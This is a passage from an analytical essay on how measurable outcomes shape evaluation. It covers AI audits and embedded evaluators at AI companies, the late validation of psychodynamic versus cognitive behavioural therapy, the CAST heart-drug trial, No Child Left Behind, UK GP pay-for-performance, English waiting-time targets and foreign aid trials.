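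The disadvantage is that good procedures don't guarantee a good product. Two funeral companies could hold the same certificate even if one's chatbot consoled people and the other's made them feel worse. A buyer would learn that both companies had a system for noticing problems, but not whether either had noticed this one. In medicine, checks on procedure are added to evidence about the product. American device makers have to meet quality-system requirements, which have followed another ISO standard since February 2026, and also get the device itself through FDA review. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may never have had its product tested by outsiders.

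### What the new audits examine

Laws and agreements from the past year are bringing auditors to the largest AI developers, and these too start with procedure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires such companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Outsiders can then check a company's conduct against its published framework. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

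The White House has a faster timetable but relies on voluntary commitments. Under an accord signed in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum those auditors should expect. Internal controls are the checks a company imposes on itself, such as rules on who must approve a release, so a company could meet a standard for them regardless of what its models can do.

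An audit that checks a developer against its own framework has the same gaps as the framework. OpenAI's framework for the EU and California has no capability tiers for harmful manipulation, so an auditor could confirm that OpenAI had followed every step and still have no finding on whether a model was dangerously persuasive. The audit would be more useful for biology and hacking, where OpenAI has committed to thresholds and an auditor can ask whether the tests behind them were good. Such audits could widen the difference between capabilities that already have a score and those that don't, unless the rules let auditors report on what a framework leaves out.

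### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies, where they can see more than a score or a policy document. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

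OpenAI divided its embedded assessments among four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators with this kind of access can report judgements as well as scores. They might conclude that staff take a safety review seriously or treat it as a formality, or that a test is too easy for the model being tested. Bank examiners similarly rate a bank's management on a five-point scale, alongside its capital and earnings. They judge management without a formula, but have to defend the rating with what they saw.

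Readers can learn from an agreed scope what each of OpenAI's assessors set out to examine, but assessors may not ask questions that nobody wrote into it, and the easiest questions to write down are often those with measurable answers. Anthropic's wider access lets METR follow up unexpected findings, but relies heavily on the judgement of six people from one organisation. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while an AI company can decide not to invite its evaluators back.

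Judgements are harder to repeat than scores, and a company can dismiss a judgement it dislikes as opinion. The usual remedy is for a second evaluator to review the same evidence independently. OpenAI's four assessors could do this if their scopes overlapped. METR works at both companies and could apply the same standards to each, but with different access and under different rules on what it may publish.

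## Measurable outcomes and the order in which medical treatments were validated

In the 1990s, American psychologists drew up a list of psychotherapies with good scientific support. Most of the therapies on it were much easier to test than those left off. Researchers have since run many more trials of one of the harder-to-test therapies, so we can now ask whether it gained that support later because it worked less well.

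The easier therapy to test was cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment meant to change particular thoughts and habits, usually within a few months. A depressed patient might write down gloomy predictions, compare them with what happens, and plan something to do each day. In psychodynamic therapy, which grew out of Freud's psychoanalysis, the therapist and patient look for unconscious conflicts and for patterns that recur in the patient's relationships, including the one with the therapist. It can be short, but traditionally has no fixed end.

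### The rules for a supported therapy

The task force that wrote the list began work in 1993 under the American Psychological Association's clinical psychology division (Division 12). According to the Canadian Psychological Association's *Empirically Supported Treatments in Psychology*, one motive was concern about the future of psychological services as American health care came under pressure to cut costs. Psychologists also had to compete with psychiatry. Wampold (1997) quotes the task force as wanting to emphasise "a variety of psychotherapies of proven efficacy".

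Chambless and Hollon (1998), in *Defining Empirically Supported Therapies*, explain that they don't ask whether a therapy works in general, but whether it works for a specific problem or group of people. Under the 1998 version of the rules, which Chambless and Ollendick (2001) reproduce in *Empirically Supported Psychological Interventions*, a "well-established" therapy normally needed:

- at least two good experiments in which it beat a placebo or another treatment, or matched an established one
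- a treatment manual, or an equally clear description of what the therapist does
- a clearly specified group of patients, such as adults with panic disorder
- positive results from at least two independent teams

A series of rigorous experiments on single patients could replace group trials. Therapies that had only been shown to work better than a waiting list could receive a lower grade, "probably efficacious".

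Each rule had a sensible purpose. Therapists who call their work "psychodynamic" may do very different things, so without a manual nobody knows what a successful trial has shown to work. Requiring a second team guards against a fluke or a biased investigator. The rules applied to every school of therapy. The Canadian Psychological Association notes that the task force removed two behavioural treatments from its list because nobody had yet specified which problem they were meant to treat, not because of negative evidence.

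The list grew from 25 treatments in 1995 to 71 in 1998. Most were behavioural or cognitive behavioural. Psychodynamic therapy appeared only in brief forms, for conditions such as depression and opiate dependence. The association's accreditation rules for training programmes soon included some training in the listed treatments, so the list began to influence what new psychologists learned.

### Why CBT fitted first

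Chambless and Hollon estimate that a trial comparing two therapies needs about 50 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Treating 50 patients takes 800 sessions if the therapy lasts 16 sessions, and about 5,000 if it is weekly for two years. Researchers also can't reasonably leave a control group of depressed people on a waiting list for two years.

Long therapies are harder to study as well as more expensive. *The Empirical Status of Empirically Supported Psychotherapies* (Westen, Novotny and Thompson-Brenner, 2004) points out that the longer a therapy lasts, the more the treatment varies from one patient to the next, and the harder it becomes to tell what caused an improvement. The therapies listed as empirically supported typically lasted 6 to 16 sessions. A therapist who sets the agenda for each session can also follow a manual more closely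 than one who waits to hear what the patient brings up.

CBT's goals were also easier to measure. If a therapist sets out to reduce panic attacks, a researcher can count them. Many psychodynamic therapists hope to change how a patient relates to other people, a change that may take longer to appear and is harder to define. Chambless and Hollon wanted researchers to measure general functioning and quality of life as well as symptoms, but found that few studies had done so.

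### What short trials can test

Westen and colleagues accept that therapists need evidence, but they object to some of the assumptions behind the trials, including that a patient has one main problem and that a therapist can treat it briefly without dealing with the patient's personality. These assumptions suit some conditions, such as a simple phobia, much better than others. Most psychiatric conditions occur alongside another one in 50% to 90% of cases, and between a third and a half of people who seek help don't meet the criteria for any diagnosis. A trial that admits only people with one clear diagnosis therefore excludes many people who seek help.

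The paper's strongest example is a treatment for bulimia, an eating disorder that involves bingeing and purging. Researchers testing CBT chose interpersonal therapy, which deals with a patient's relationships, as a credible comparison. To keep the two treatments distinct, they told the interpersonal therapists not to discuss eating after the first few sessions. Interpersonal therapy did unexpectedly well, and its patients caught up with the CBT group in the months after treatment. Therapists using the later manual for treating bulimia with interpersonal therapy were still supposed to say little about eating, even though this rule had only made the experiment cleaner and nobody had found that it helped patients.

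Westen and colleagues conclude that the best predictors of whether a therapy gets onto the list may be whether anyone has the motivation and money to test it, and whether it fits a brief format. On this view, the testing methods excluded long therapies before anyone knew whether they worked.

Supported therapies could also look more effective than they were. Westen and colleagues describe a trial of cognitive therapy for depression in which 50 of the 64 patients who completed treatment recovered at least partly. A year later, only 29 were still well and had needed no further treatment, which is 38% of the 76 who started. Westen and colleagues also give the 29 as a share of the 130 people screened, or 22%, but this understates the therapy's success because it counts people who never received the therapy as if it had failed them.

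### The case for the criteria

In *Jousting With Straw Men*, Weisz, Weersing and Henggeler (2005) respond to the claim that trials can only handle brief treatments by pointing out that researchers had already tested long and flexible ones. Assertive community treatment, which offers people with severe and lasting mental illness help around the clock with no time limit, had been through more than 25 randomised trials. This is a good answer, but it is less helpful to psychodynamic therapy, because researchers can count days in hospital for severe mental illness but have no equally simple count for a change in someone's relationships. Henggeler holds shares in a company that licenses multisystemic therapy for young offenders, another programme the paper defends.

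Weisz and colleagues pooled studies in which therapists treated children as they saw fit, and found an average effect of about zero. In one trial, children received an average of 60 individual sessions and did no better than a control group who got only school tutoring. Clinical judgement failed a fair test in that trial, which is a good reason not to assume that a popular but untested therapy works.

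For adults, too, individually designed treatment doesn't always work better than following a manual. Chambless and Ollendick found three studies that compared the two, and none showed a statistically significant advantage for individual design. In a study of phobias, patients did better with the standard treatment, largely because some therapists who designed their own left out exposure, the best-supported treatment for phobias, in which the patient gradually faces the feared thing.

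Chambless and Ollendick also argue that the listed therapies work better than other therapies for some conditions. In four studies of obsessive-compulsive disorder, exposure combined with resisting compulsive rituals worked better than relaxation training. In another study, CBT worked better than non-directive therapy for generalised anxiety. But they found no advantage in adults with depression. The successful comparisons were mostly with relaxation or supportive conversation, so they show that the type of therapy can matter, but not that CBT is better than psychodynamic therapy.

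Other schools of therapy could have run their own trials sooner. Leichsenring, Luyten and colleagues acknowledge in *Psychodynamic therapy meets evidence-based medicine* that their field neglected efficacy research for a long time. Midgley, Mortimer and colleagues (2021) similarly report in *The Evidence-Base for Psychodynamic Psychotherapy With Children and Adolescents* that the field was slow to test the effectiveness of psychodynamic therapy for children. Brief psychodynamic therapy was about as easy to test as CBT, but CBT researchers were more willing to test their work, so difficulty of measurement explains only part of the delay.

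### Untested and ineffective therapies

According to Chambless and Ollendick, a therapy could be missing from the list because it had done badly in trials, because nobody had tested it, or because the reviewers hadn't got round to it. The reviewers mostly didn't try to identify treatments that failed. The Society of Clinical Psychology's public page, *Empirically Supported Treatments*, says that well-known therapies are usually missing because nobody has tested them in controlled studies, not because anyone found them ineffective or harmful.

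People can easily forget this distinction. Westen and colleagues cite a 2002 monograph on depression that observed that few therapists practised the supported therapies and concluded that many patients lacked "adequate treatment". That conclusion follows only if the other therapies were inadequate, which nobody had shown. The division's page also advises patients to try a supported therapy first. This is sensible for someone who has to choose today, but it puts untested therapies at a disadvantage, however good they may be.

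Researchers have tested other therapies, but in trials too small to teach them much. Chambless and Hollon cite a review of psychotherapy trials in which the median group had 12 patients. A trial that small will probably miss a medium-sized difference, so a finding of "no significant difference" may mean that two therapies are equally good or that the trial was too small to detect a difference.

### Later comparisons of the two therapies

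To show that two treatments are equally good, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a difference that large. Christiane Steinert and colleagues did this in 2017 by combining 23 randomised trials that included 2,751 patients in total. They compared psychodynamic therapy with treatments already known to work (CBT in 21 trials and antidepressants in the other two). The team included supporters of psychodynamic therapy and supporters of CBT. The editorial *The Evolution of Meta-Analysis in Psychotherapy Research* called the analysis ground-breaking.

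The team set the limit at 0.25 standard deviations, near the strict end of the values other researchers had proposed (0.24 to 0.60). In the table, a negative number means psychodynamic therapy did worse.

| Outcome | Average difference | 90% interval | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main symptoms at the end of treatment | −0.15 | −0.23 to −0.08 | Yes |
| Main symptoms at the latest follow-up | −0.05 | −0.14 to 0.04 | Yes |
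| Social, work and personality functioning | 0.17 | −0.03 to 0.36 | No |

The whole interval is below zero, so CBT and the other established treatments did slightly better on symptoms at the end of treatment. If the scores are normally distributed, a difference of 0.15 means a randomly chosen patient from the established treatments would do better than one from psychodynamic therapy about 54% of the time. With a limit of 0.20, the team could not have declared the therapies equivalent at the end of treatment. *Equivalence of Psychodynamic Therapy to Other Established Treatments* (2017), a letter in the same journal, disputed the strength of the evidence and its clinical relevance.

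The gap had mostly closed by the follow-up. Psychodynamic therapy had a small lead in functioning, though that lead could easily be due to chance. Functioning is harder to measure than symptoms and closer to what many psychodynamic therapists aim for. Only four of the trials dealt with anxiety disorders, so the analysis is a weak test of the claim that CBT is better for particular kinds of anxiety.

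Leichsenring and colleagues then reviewed the evidence under updated criteria. They published their plan in *Empirically supported psychodynamic psychotherapy for common mental disorders* (2022), and in 2023 they published the results of this "umbrella review", a review of existing meta-analyses. They found high-quality evidence that psychodynamic therapy beats control conditions for depression and for disorders that centre on physical symptoms, and moderate-quality evidence that it does so for anxiety and personality disorders and that it works as well as other therapies. Most of the team specialise in psychodynamic therapy, but a larger 2023 analysis of depression treatment by Pim Cuijpers and colleagues also found little difference between therapies. Across 409 trials, CBT had an advantage of 0.79 standard deviations over control conditions such as waiting lists, but only 0.06 over other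 psychotherapies.

For depression at least, then, psychodynamic therapy's late validation was a poor guide to its quality, though this conclusion applies only to the versions that researchers tested. Steinert and colleagues included only therapies with a manual or similar guidelines, so their result is little evidence about psychoanalysis several times a week for years. *The efficacy of psychodynamic psychotherapy for young adults*, a later review, covered treatments lasting from four sessions to eight years but found only one study of psychoanalysis five times a week. About half the studies aimed mainly to reduce symptoms, and only six assessed social functioning. Psychodynamic therapy gained scientific support partly by becoming more like the treatments that were already easy to test, and its open-ended form remains largely untested.

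How much patients lost by the delay is less clear. The 2017 editorial warned that psychodynamic therapy was becoming marginal and patients might soon struggle to find it. But the list didn't quickly move most therapists to CBT. Some years after it appeared, Science News' *Questions on the Couch* reported that few training programmes included cognitive therapy and only a minority of practising therapists used it. If the therapies are about equally good on average, patients who get one instead of the other lose little on average. The loss would fall mainly on people who need a second option. Westen and colleagues estimated that, for most disorders, 40% to 60% of patients don't respond to a first supported therapy.

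### Fewer irregular heartbeats and more deaths

Psychodynamic therapy gained recognition late, partly because its effects were hard to measure. Some heart drugs, by contrast, did well on an easily measured outcome but increased deaths.

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, which a portable recorder can count over a day. People with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the beats. The count was inexpensive, objective and available within days. But it was only a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for survival, which is what patients take a heart drug for.

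The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and still had frequent extra beats. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only the patients whose extra beats a drug suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. Every patient who took a drug in the main trial had therefore already responded well by the surrogate measure, the suppression of extra beats.

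Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a matching placebo (3.5%). That is about five extra deaths for every 100 people treated. The organisers stopped giving both drugs and continued with a third, moricizine. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. The organisers stopped that part of the trial too.

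Extra heartbeats are partly a sign of a damaged heart. A drug can suppress them without repairing the damage, and these drugs probably also made some hearts more prone to a fatal rhythm. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Extra beats did predict death in untreated patients, but observing those patients could not show what would happen when a drug changed the number of beats.

Blood pressure has been a much better surrogate. In 2016, Dena Ettehad and colleagues combined 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants and found that lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg reduced strokes by 27% and deaths from all causes by 13%. Doctors can trust the measure because many trials of different kinds of drugs recorded both blood pressure and patients' health outcomes. But they can't always choose between drugs by blood pressure alone. In ALLHAT, a large American trial, patients on doxazosin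 developed heart failure about twice as often as patients on an older drug, although their average blood pressure was only slightly higher.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI benchmark needs the same kind of validation as blood pressure. Researchers need to raise the score in several ways, such as by changing the training data or the reward, and check each time whether the model also becomes more useful. It isn't enough that better models usually have higher scores, just as it wasn't enough that healthier hearts had fewer extra beats. METR compared test results with the decisions of software maintainers, which provides a measure of usefulness, but it didn't vary the models' training.

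In both psychotherapy and AI evaluation, tests appeared first where the task was short, the instructions were explicit and the result was easy to count. People then mistook a lack of tests for a lack of quality. But the children's therapists did no better than tutors, so a buyer can't assume that a language model is good at an untested skill either.

Once researchers were willing to run trials of psychotherapy, they could give patients in both groups the same depression questionnaire. CAST was even easier to interpret, because everyone agreed on what counted as a death. Many AI capabilities lack a comparable measure. For example, nobody has a similar questionnaire for whether an AI system manages a team well.

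CBT for depression has changed slowly enough that a trial from 1995 is still informative, whereas a developer may replace an AI model before a two-year study of it has finished. AI evaluators therefore have a stronger reason than medical researchers to use surrogates. They also have more reason to distrust them, because training can adapt a model to its score, while a drug's chemistry doesn't change in response to a heart recording.

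The two cases also differ because training a model on mathematics can improve its conversation too, whereas a CBT trial does nothing to improve a psychodynamic therapist. But psychodynamic therapy had researchers within the profession who eventually organised trials to defend it. An unmeasured skill in a general-purpose model may have no such group.

### Therapy chatbots and CBT

Most therapy chatbots have started from CBT, at least among the best-known ones tested in randomised trials. Woebot, an early example, guided users through CBT exercises. In a 2017 trial, 70 students used either Woebot or an electronic book about depression for two weeks. The Woebot group ended with fewer symptoms of depression, by 0.44 standard deviations, but the groups did not differ in anxiety. Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built on a generative language model, also drew on CBT. In a four-week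 trial with 210 adults, published in 2025, its users improved more than people on a waiting list, and those with depression reported that their symptoms fell by 51% on average. Tess is an exception because it combined CBT with several other approaches.

These few products aren't a full count, and their developers might choose CBT for several reasons. A manual that tells a therapist what to do in each session is easy to turn into a script for software. CBT also has many trials that a company can cite, and short questionnaires that users can fill in on a phone. The features that helped CBT get onto the psychologists' list also help software developers, so the early trials may be shaping which kind of therapy people can get from a machine.

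The chatbot trials don't show that CBT was the best choice. Woebot's users did better than people given a book, and Therabot's did better than people on a waiting list, but neither trial included a chatbot that used another kind of therapy, and both measured symptoms over weeks. A useful next trial would randomly assign people to a CBT chatbot, a psychodynamic chatbot or a general-purpose one, and a year later measure their relationships and work as well as their symptoms. This would be slow by the standards of AI development, but the researchers could use questionnaires already tested in psychotherapy trials.

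## Measured and unmeasured goals in schools, health services and foreign aid

Schools and hospitals allow a more direct test of displacement than psychotherapy does, because we know when governments began to reward or punish them for particular results, and researchers sometimes have data on the work those results left out. There is much less evidence from foreign aid, although aid experts have made the boldest claims about displacement.

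### No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act became US law in January 2002. It required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade (roughly ages 8 to 14) and at least once in the last years of high school. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and kept missing their targets faced increasingly severe penalties, up to having their staff replaced.

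The law covered the whole country at once, so no state escaped it. Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, found a comparison group in the roughly 30 states that already had similar rules, where the law should have changed less. In simplified form, they estimated

effect = (actual score − earlier trend) in new states − (actual score − earlier trend) in states with older rules

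The scores came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, an exam that the federal government gives to a random sample of pupils. No job or school depends on the results, so teachers have no reason to prepare pupils for the exam.

By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and the share of fourth-graders with at least basic skills by 10 percentage points. The estimated gain in eighth-grade mathematics was 0.10 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Dee and Jacob found no consistent effect on reading. Their method misses any effect that was the same in both groups of states, so the full effect may have been larger.

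Measured gains can depend on which exam is used. Dee and Jacob cite an earlier study of Chicago, where scores rose after the city began holding schools accountable, but younger pupils did not make similar gains on a state exam that carried no consequences. Chapter 16 of *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for test designers, states more generally that evidence of a test's validity from a low-stakes setting is inadequate once officials use the test to judge schools.

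Schools clearly moved time towards the tested subjects. Dee and Jacob used surveys from several years that asked teachers how many hours they spent on each subject. The law raised the share of core teaching time spent on mathematics and English by 3.6 percentage points, or about 45 minutes a week. Total time on the four core subjects hardly changed, so the extra minutes came from the other two, science and social studies, which together lost about a seventh of their share.

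Other surveys give very different impressions of the shift. In a Center on Education Policy survey, 62% of school districts said they had increased elementary teaching time for mathematics or English since 2001–02, and most of these had cut other subjects or breaks. Over half of the districts that added English time added at least 150 minutes a week. But in a government survey, 90% of elementary teachers reported no change in time for the arts between 2004–05 and 2006–07. That period began after the law had been in force for two years, so the survey would have missed any early cuts. The district survey relied on officials' memories of changes over five years.

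Less teaching time doesn't necessarily mean less learning. Most of the extra time went to English, yet reading scores didn't clearly improve, while mathematics scores rose without a significant increase in teaching time. Finding out whether pupils learned less science therefore required testing them in it. Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz (2014) compared schools at risk of missing their targets with very similar schools in other states where the risk was lower. The pressure to meet targets had positive or neutral effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning and on their scores in reading, mathematics and science exams that carried no consequences. All these schools were under the same law, however, so the study can't detect a harm that affected them all equally.

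Schools may also have made progress on some goals that the law didn't reward. Teachers in the newly affected states reported fewer problems with lateness, absence and apathy, an improvement of 0.22 standard deviations. However, a different statistical method more than halves that figure, and teachers may have lowered their standards. School districts also spent about $570 more per pupil each year, so schools could put more effort into mathematics without taking all of it from something else.

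The law displaced teaching time, but the best available comparison found no loss of learning in science. These studies have no test scores for history, art and music, so they can't test the claim that pupils learned less in those subjects.

Displacement can also occur between pupils. A school judged by its pass rate gains most from helping pupils just below the pass mark. Dee and Jacob cite a Chicago study in which pupils near the mark improved while the weakest stayed the same or did worse. But in their own national data, fourth-graders improved in mathematics at every level, including the lowest.

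### Payments to family doctors

In 2004 the UK began to link up to 25% of family doctors' income to the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a list of 146 indicators. A practice earned points, for example, for the share of its diabetic patients whose blood pressure it had recorded. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 activities that the scheme rewarded and 19 that it didn't. They projected each activity's trend from the three years to March 2003 and compared the projection with what happened. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

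| Activity | First year of payments | Third year of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement, rewarded | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Measurement, unrewarded | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Prescribing, rewarded | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Prescribing, unrewarded | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Doctors carried out unrewarded measurements for a larger share of patients in the third year than in the first, an increase of 6.3 percentage points. Unrewarded care appears to have been displaced only because this increase was smaller than the earlier trend would have produced, and that conclusion holds only if the trend would have continued.

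There are good reasons to doubt that the earlier trend would have continued. Before the scheme, the share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood sugar test on record rose from 25% to 46% in two years. The projection put it at 91% by 2006–07, and the actual figure was 78%. Activities that start from a low level often grow quickly, then slow as doctors reach the patients who rarely visit or refuse tests. Rewarded measurement slowed even more between the first and third years, by 10.6 points relative to its projection, compared with 5.9 points for unrewarded measurement. A general slowdown could explain much of the shortfall in both.

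Doran and colleagues checked their method by using the first two years to predict the third, and it worked well. But a trend that holds for one more year may not hold for four. Because the scheme began across the whole country at once, they had no practices outside it to compare against.

Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. After one year, the median rewarded indicator was 6.1 points above its earlier trend, and the median unrewarded indicator was level with its trend. After three years, the rewarded median was only 0.7 points above trend and the unrewarded median was 1.9 points below. The review doesn't independently confirm the decline in unrewarded indicators, because all its figures for them come from Doran and colleagues.

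Doing rewarded work sometimes led doctors to do more unrewarded work too. They recorded the weight of patients with osteoarthritis far more often than the earlier trend predicted, perhaps because weighing people had become routine. Ho and colleagues also cite studies in which doctors gave more advice on smoking to patients for whom they earned nothing extra. However, patients surveyed after the scheme began reported seeing the same doctor slightly less consistently, and the indicators didn't measure this continuity.

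The payments may also have drawn effort to the less useful of the rewarded tasks. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* found no link between how much meeting an indicator paid and how much it was likely to improve health. Five of the six largest first-year increases were in recording whether patients smoked, which takes a single question. Some of those patients had probably been asked before, but nobody had written down the answer.

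Many doctors disliked the scheme. Health officials in Tower Hamlets, east London, let practices switch without losing money to a scheme that promoted more holistic care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports that 29 of 36 practices did so. Their choice suggests that they thought the indicators got in the way of other work, but it doesn't show that patients had received worse care.

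The payments probably displaced some other care, but the effect was probably small and its size is uncertain. Scotland ended the payments in 2016 while England kept a version of them, which allows a better test. If the payments had been crowding out other care, that care should have improved in Scotland compared with England. Studies of the withdrawal have instead looked at the care that used to earn payments, which got worse.

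### English waiting-time targets

From 2001 the British government gave each hospital organisation in England a rating of up to three stars, based mainly on a few key targets such as waiting times. Managers of badly rated hospitals risked public shaming and dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) compared England with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had the same kind of health service but no such ratings.

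By March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited over a year for planned hospital treatment. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, where waits had generally not improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in English emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

Hospitals supplied these figures themselves, and nobody audited them systematically. Bevan and Hood call this an "audit hole" and describe several ways in which hospitals and ambulance services exploited it:

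- A third of ambulance services had altered response times to bring them under the eight-minute target.
- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, so that the four-hour clock didn't start.
- Some drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when inspectors measured emergency waits.
- At least one hospital put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

When auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations, they found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

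Patient surveys offer a rough way to separate real improvement from altered records. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had, so the official figure was probably too high. Two years earlier, however, only 69% of patients had reported stays under four hours, which suggests that waits did fall, though by less than the official figures implied.

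The worst known harm occurred at a hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to the hospital's incident forms, 25 patients lost their sight as a result over two years, and the true number was probably higher. The case shows displacement clearly because the same clinic had to see both groups and staff recorded the harm to the patients it neglected.

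*Incentives and targets in hospital care*, a 2010 paper by Carol Propper and colleagues, compared England with Scotland and English hospitals with one another. It found that the targets had shortened waits without a detectable loss in less closely monitored work or in patients' health when they left hospital. National averages could still hide a disaster in a single clinic. Displacement did serious harm in at least one place, but there is no good evidence that it was widespread.

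### Foreign aid and randomised trials

Andrew Natsios ran USAID, then the main American aid agency, in the early 2000s. In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*, Natsios (2010) argues that in foreign aid "those programs that are most transformational are the least measurable". An agency can count the children it vaccinates, but it is harder to measure whether it has helped a health ministry learn to run its own vaccinations, and the answer may only emerge after the aid has ended. Natsios blames auditors, budget officials and Congress for demanding quick numerical results and so pushing money towards programmes that are easy to measure.

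Natsios's main evidence is how the US aid budget changed. Health programmes received about 6% of it in 1995 and nearly 30% in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance received 8% in 2009, or 4% excluding Iraq and Afghanistan.

These figures don't show that measurement caused the shift, because they include no comparison with an agency that faced fewer demands for numbers. Natsios also offers other explanations. Nobody in donor countries lobbies against fighting disease, whereas farmers and environmental groups oppose some agricultural aid, and governance reforms threaten powerful people in recipient countries. The HIV epidemic also gave the United States a strong reason to spend more on health.

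A sector's share of the aid budget can fall even as its funding rises. Natsios notes that US aid spending more than doubled after 2001. If a budget doubles while health grows from 6% to 30% of it, all other sectors combined still receive about 49% more money than before.

The claim about transformation is even harder to establish, because testing it would require measuring how much each programme transformed a country, including the programmes that are supposedly hard to measure. The eradication of smallpox is a counterexample, since officials could count every case and the result was permanent. One of Natsios's own examples suggests that results are sometimes measurable but slow to appear. USAID helped Afghanistan build a national system of clinics, and its staff warned that measurable results would take six or seven years. By 2008 deaths among children under five had fallen by 26%. A reader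 of *The Foreign Service Journal* (2021) who had worked for USAID wrote that Natsios's principle matched what officers learn in the field, but this is another opinion from inside the same agency.

Economists have a related dispute over randomised trials. Martin Ravallion, a former director of research at the World Bank, set out the critics' case in *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?* (2018). A trial needs many people or villages, and a lottery decides which of them receive the programme. This works for bed nets, school meals and cash grants, but not for a port, a trade reform or a new constitution, because a country has only one of each and the effects reach everyone. Ravallion argues that if donors and journals prefer evidence from trials, researchers will learn most about programmes that are easy to randomise, and governments may neglect the rest. He accepts that trials are useful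 but rejects ranking them above every other method.

Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo reply in *Poor Economics* (2011) that researchers can randomise much of what critics consider out of reach, including parts of how a government works. One of their examples is Benjamin Olken's experiment with road building in 608 Indonesian villages. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4%, but Olken randomly chose some villages to be told that auditors would definitely inspect their project. Corruption had looked hard to measure, but engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what they should have cost, and Olken compared those estimates with reported spending. The threat of an audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points.

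That is a strong answer to the claim that trials can study only pills and bed nets, but it is less convincing for things like ports and constitutions. Banerjee and Duflo argue that economists know little about how to produce growth or good national institutions by any method, so small improvements with good evidence are worth having. A critic can reply that a small chance of speeding up a whole country's growth may be worth more than a certain but modest gain.

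Both sides are mostly arguing about what researchers study. Ravallion has a good case that trials leave a coverage gap, but the further claim that they displace aid money is plausible and untested. Someone could test it by comparing donors that came to insist on trials with similar donors that didn't, to see whether the first group cut its spending on infrastructure and institutions.

### Why some unmeasured goals suffered

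| Case | Comparison | Measured goal | Unmeasured goals | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Child Left Behind | States with older rules; for science, similar schools under less pressure | Fourth-grade mathematics up 0.23 standard deviations, reading unclear | Other core subjects lost 45 minutes a week, science scores no worse | Shown for time, not found for science learning |
| Family doctors | Each activity's own earlier trend | Measurement 3.9 points above trend in third year | Measurement 5.6 points below trend in third year | Likely but uncertain |
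| Waiting times | Other parts of the UK | Year-long waits almost gone, against 10% to 22% elsewhere | 25 eye patients lost their sight at one hospital | Shown at one hospital, not found nationally |
| US foreign aid | None | Health's share up from 6% to nearly 30% | Governance at 8% | Asserted |

The strength of the reward largely determined how much behaviour changed. From 1996, England had a target for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some services still reached only 40% in 1999–2000. Once the target counted towards star ratings, even the worst services reached nearly 70% within a year, although some of the improvement came from altered records. American states that published their schools' results without further consequences saw no significant improvement in scores. Strong rewards also encouraged more preparation aimed narrowly at tests.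 In a 2001 survey that Dee and Jacob cite, 36% of elementary teachers in states with serious consequences for schools spent over 30 hours a year preparing pupils for tests, compared with 12% in states where the tests had few consequences.

However, a strong reward did not always harm the unmeasured work. Family doctors had up to a quarter of their income at stake, but the unrewarded activities that Doran and colleagues followed still improved on average, though more slowly than before, and patients reported only a small loss of continuity of care.

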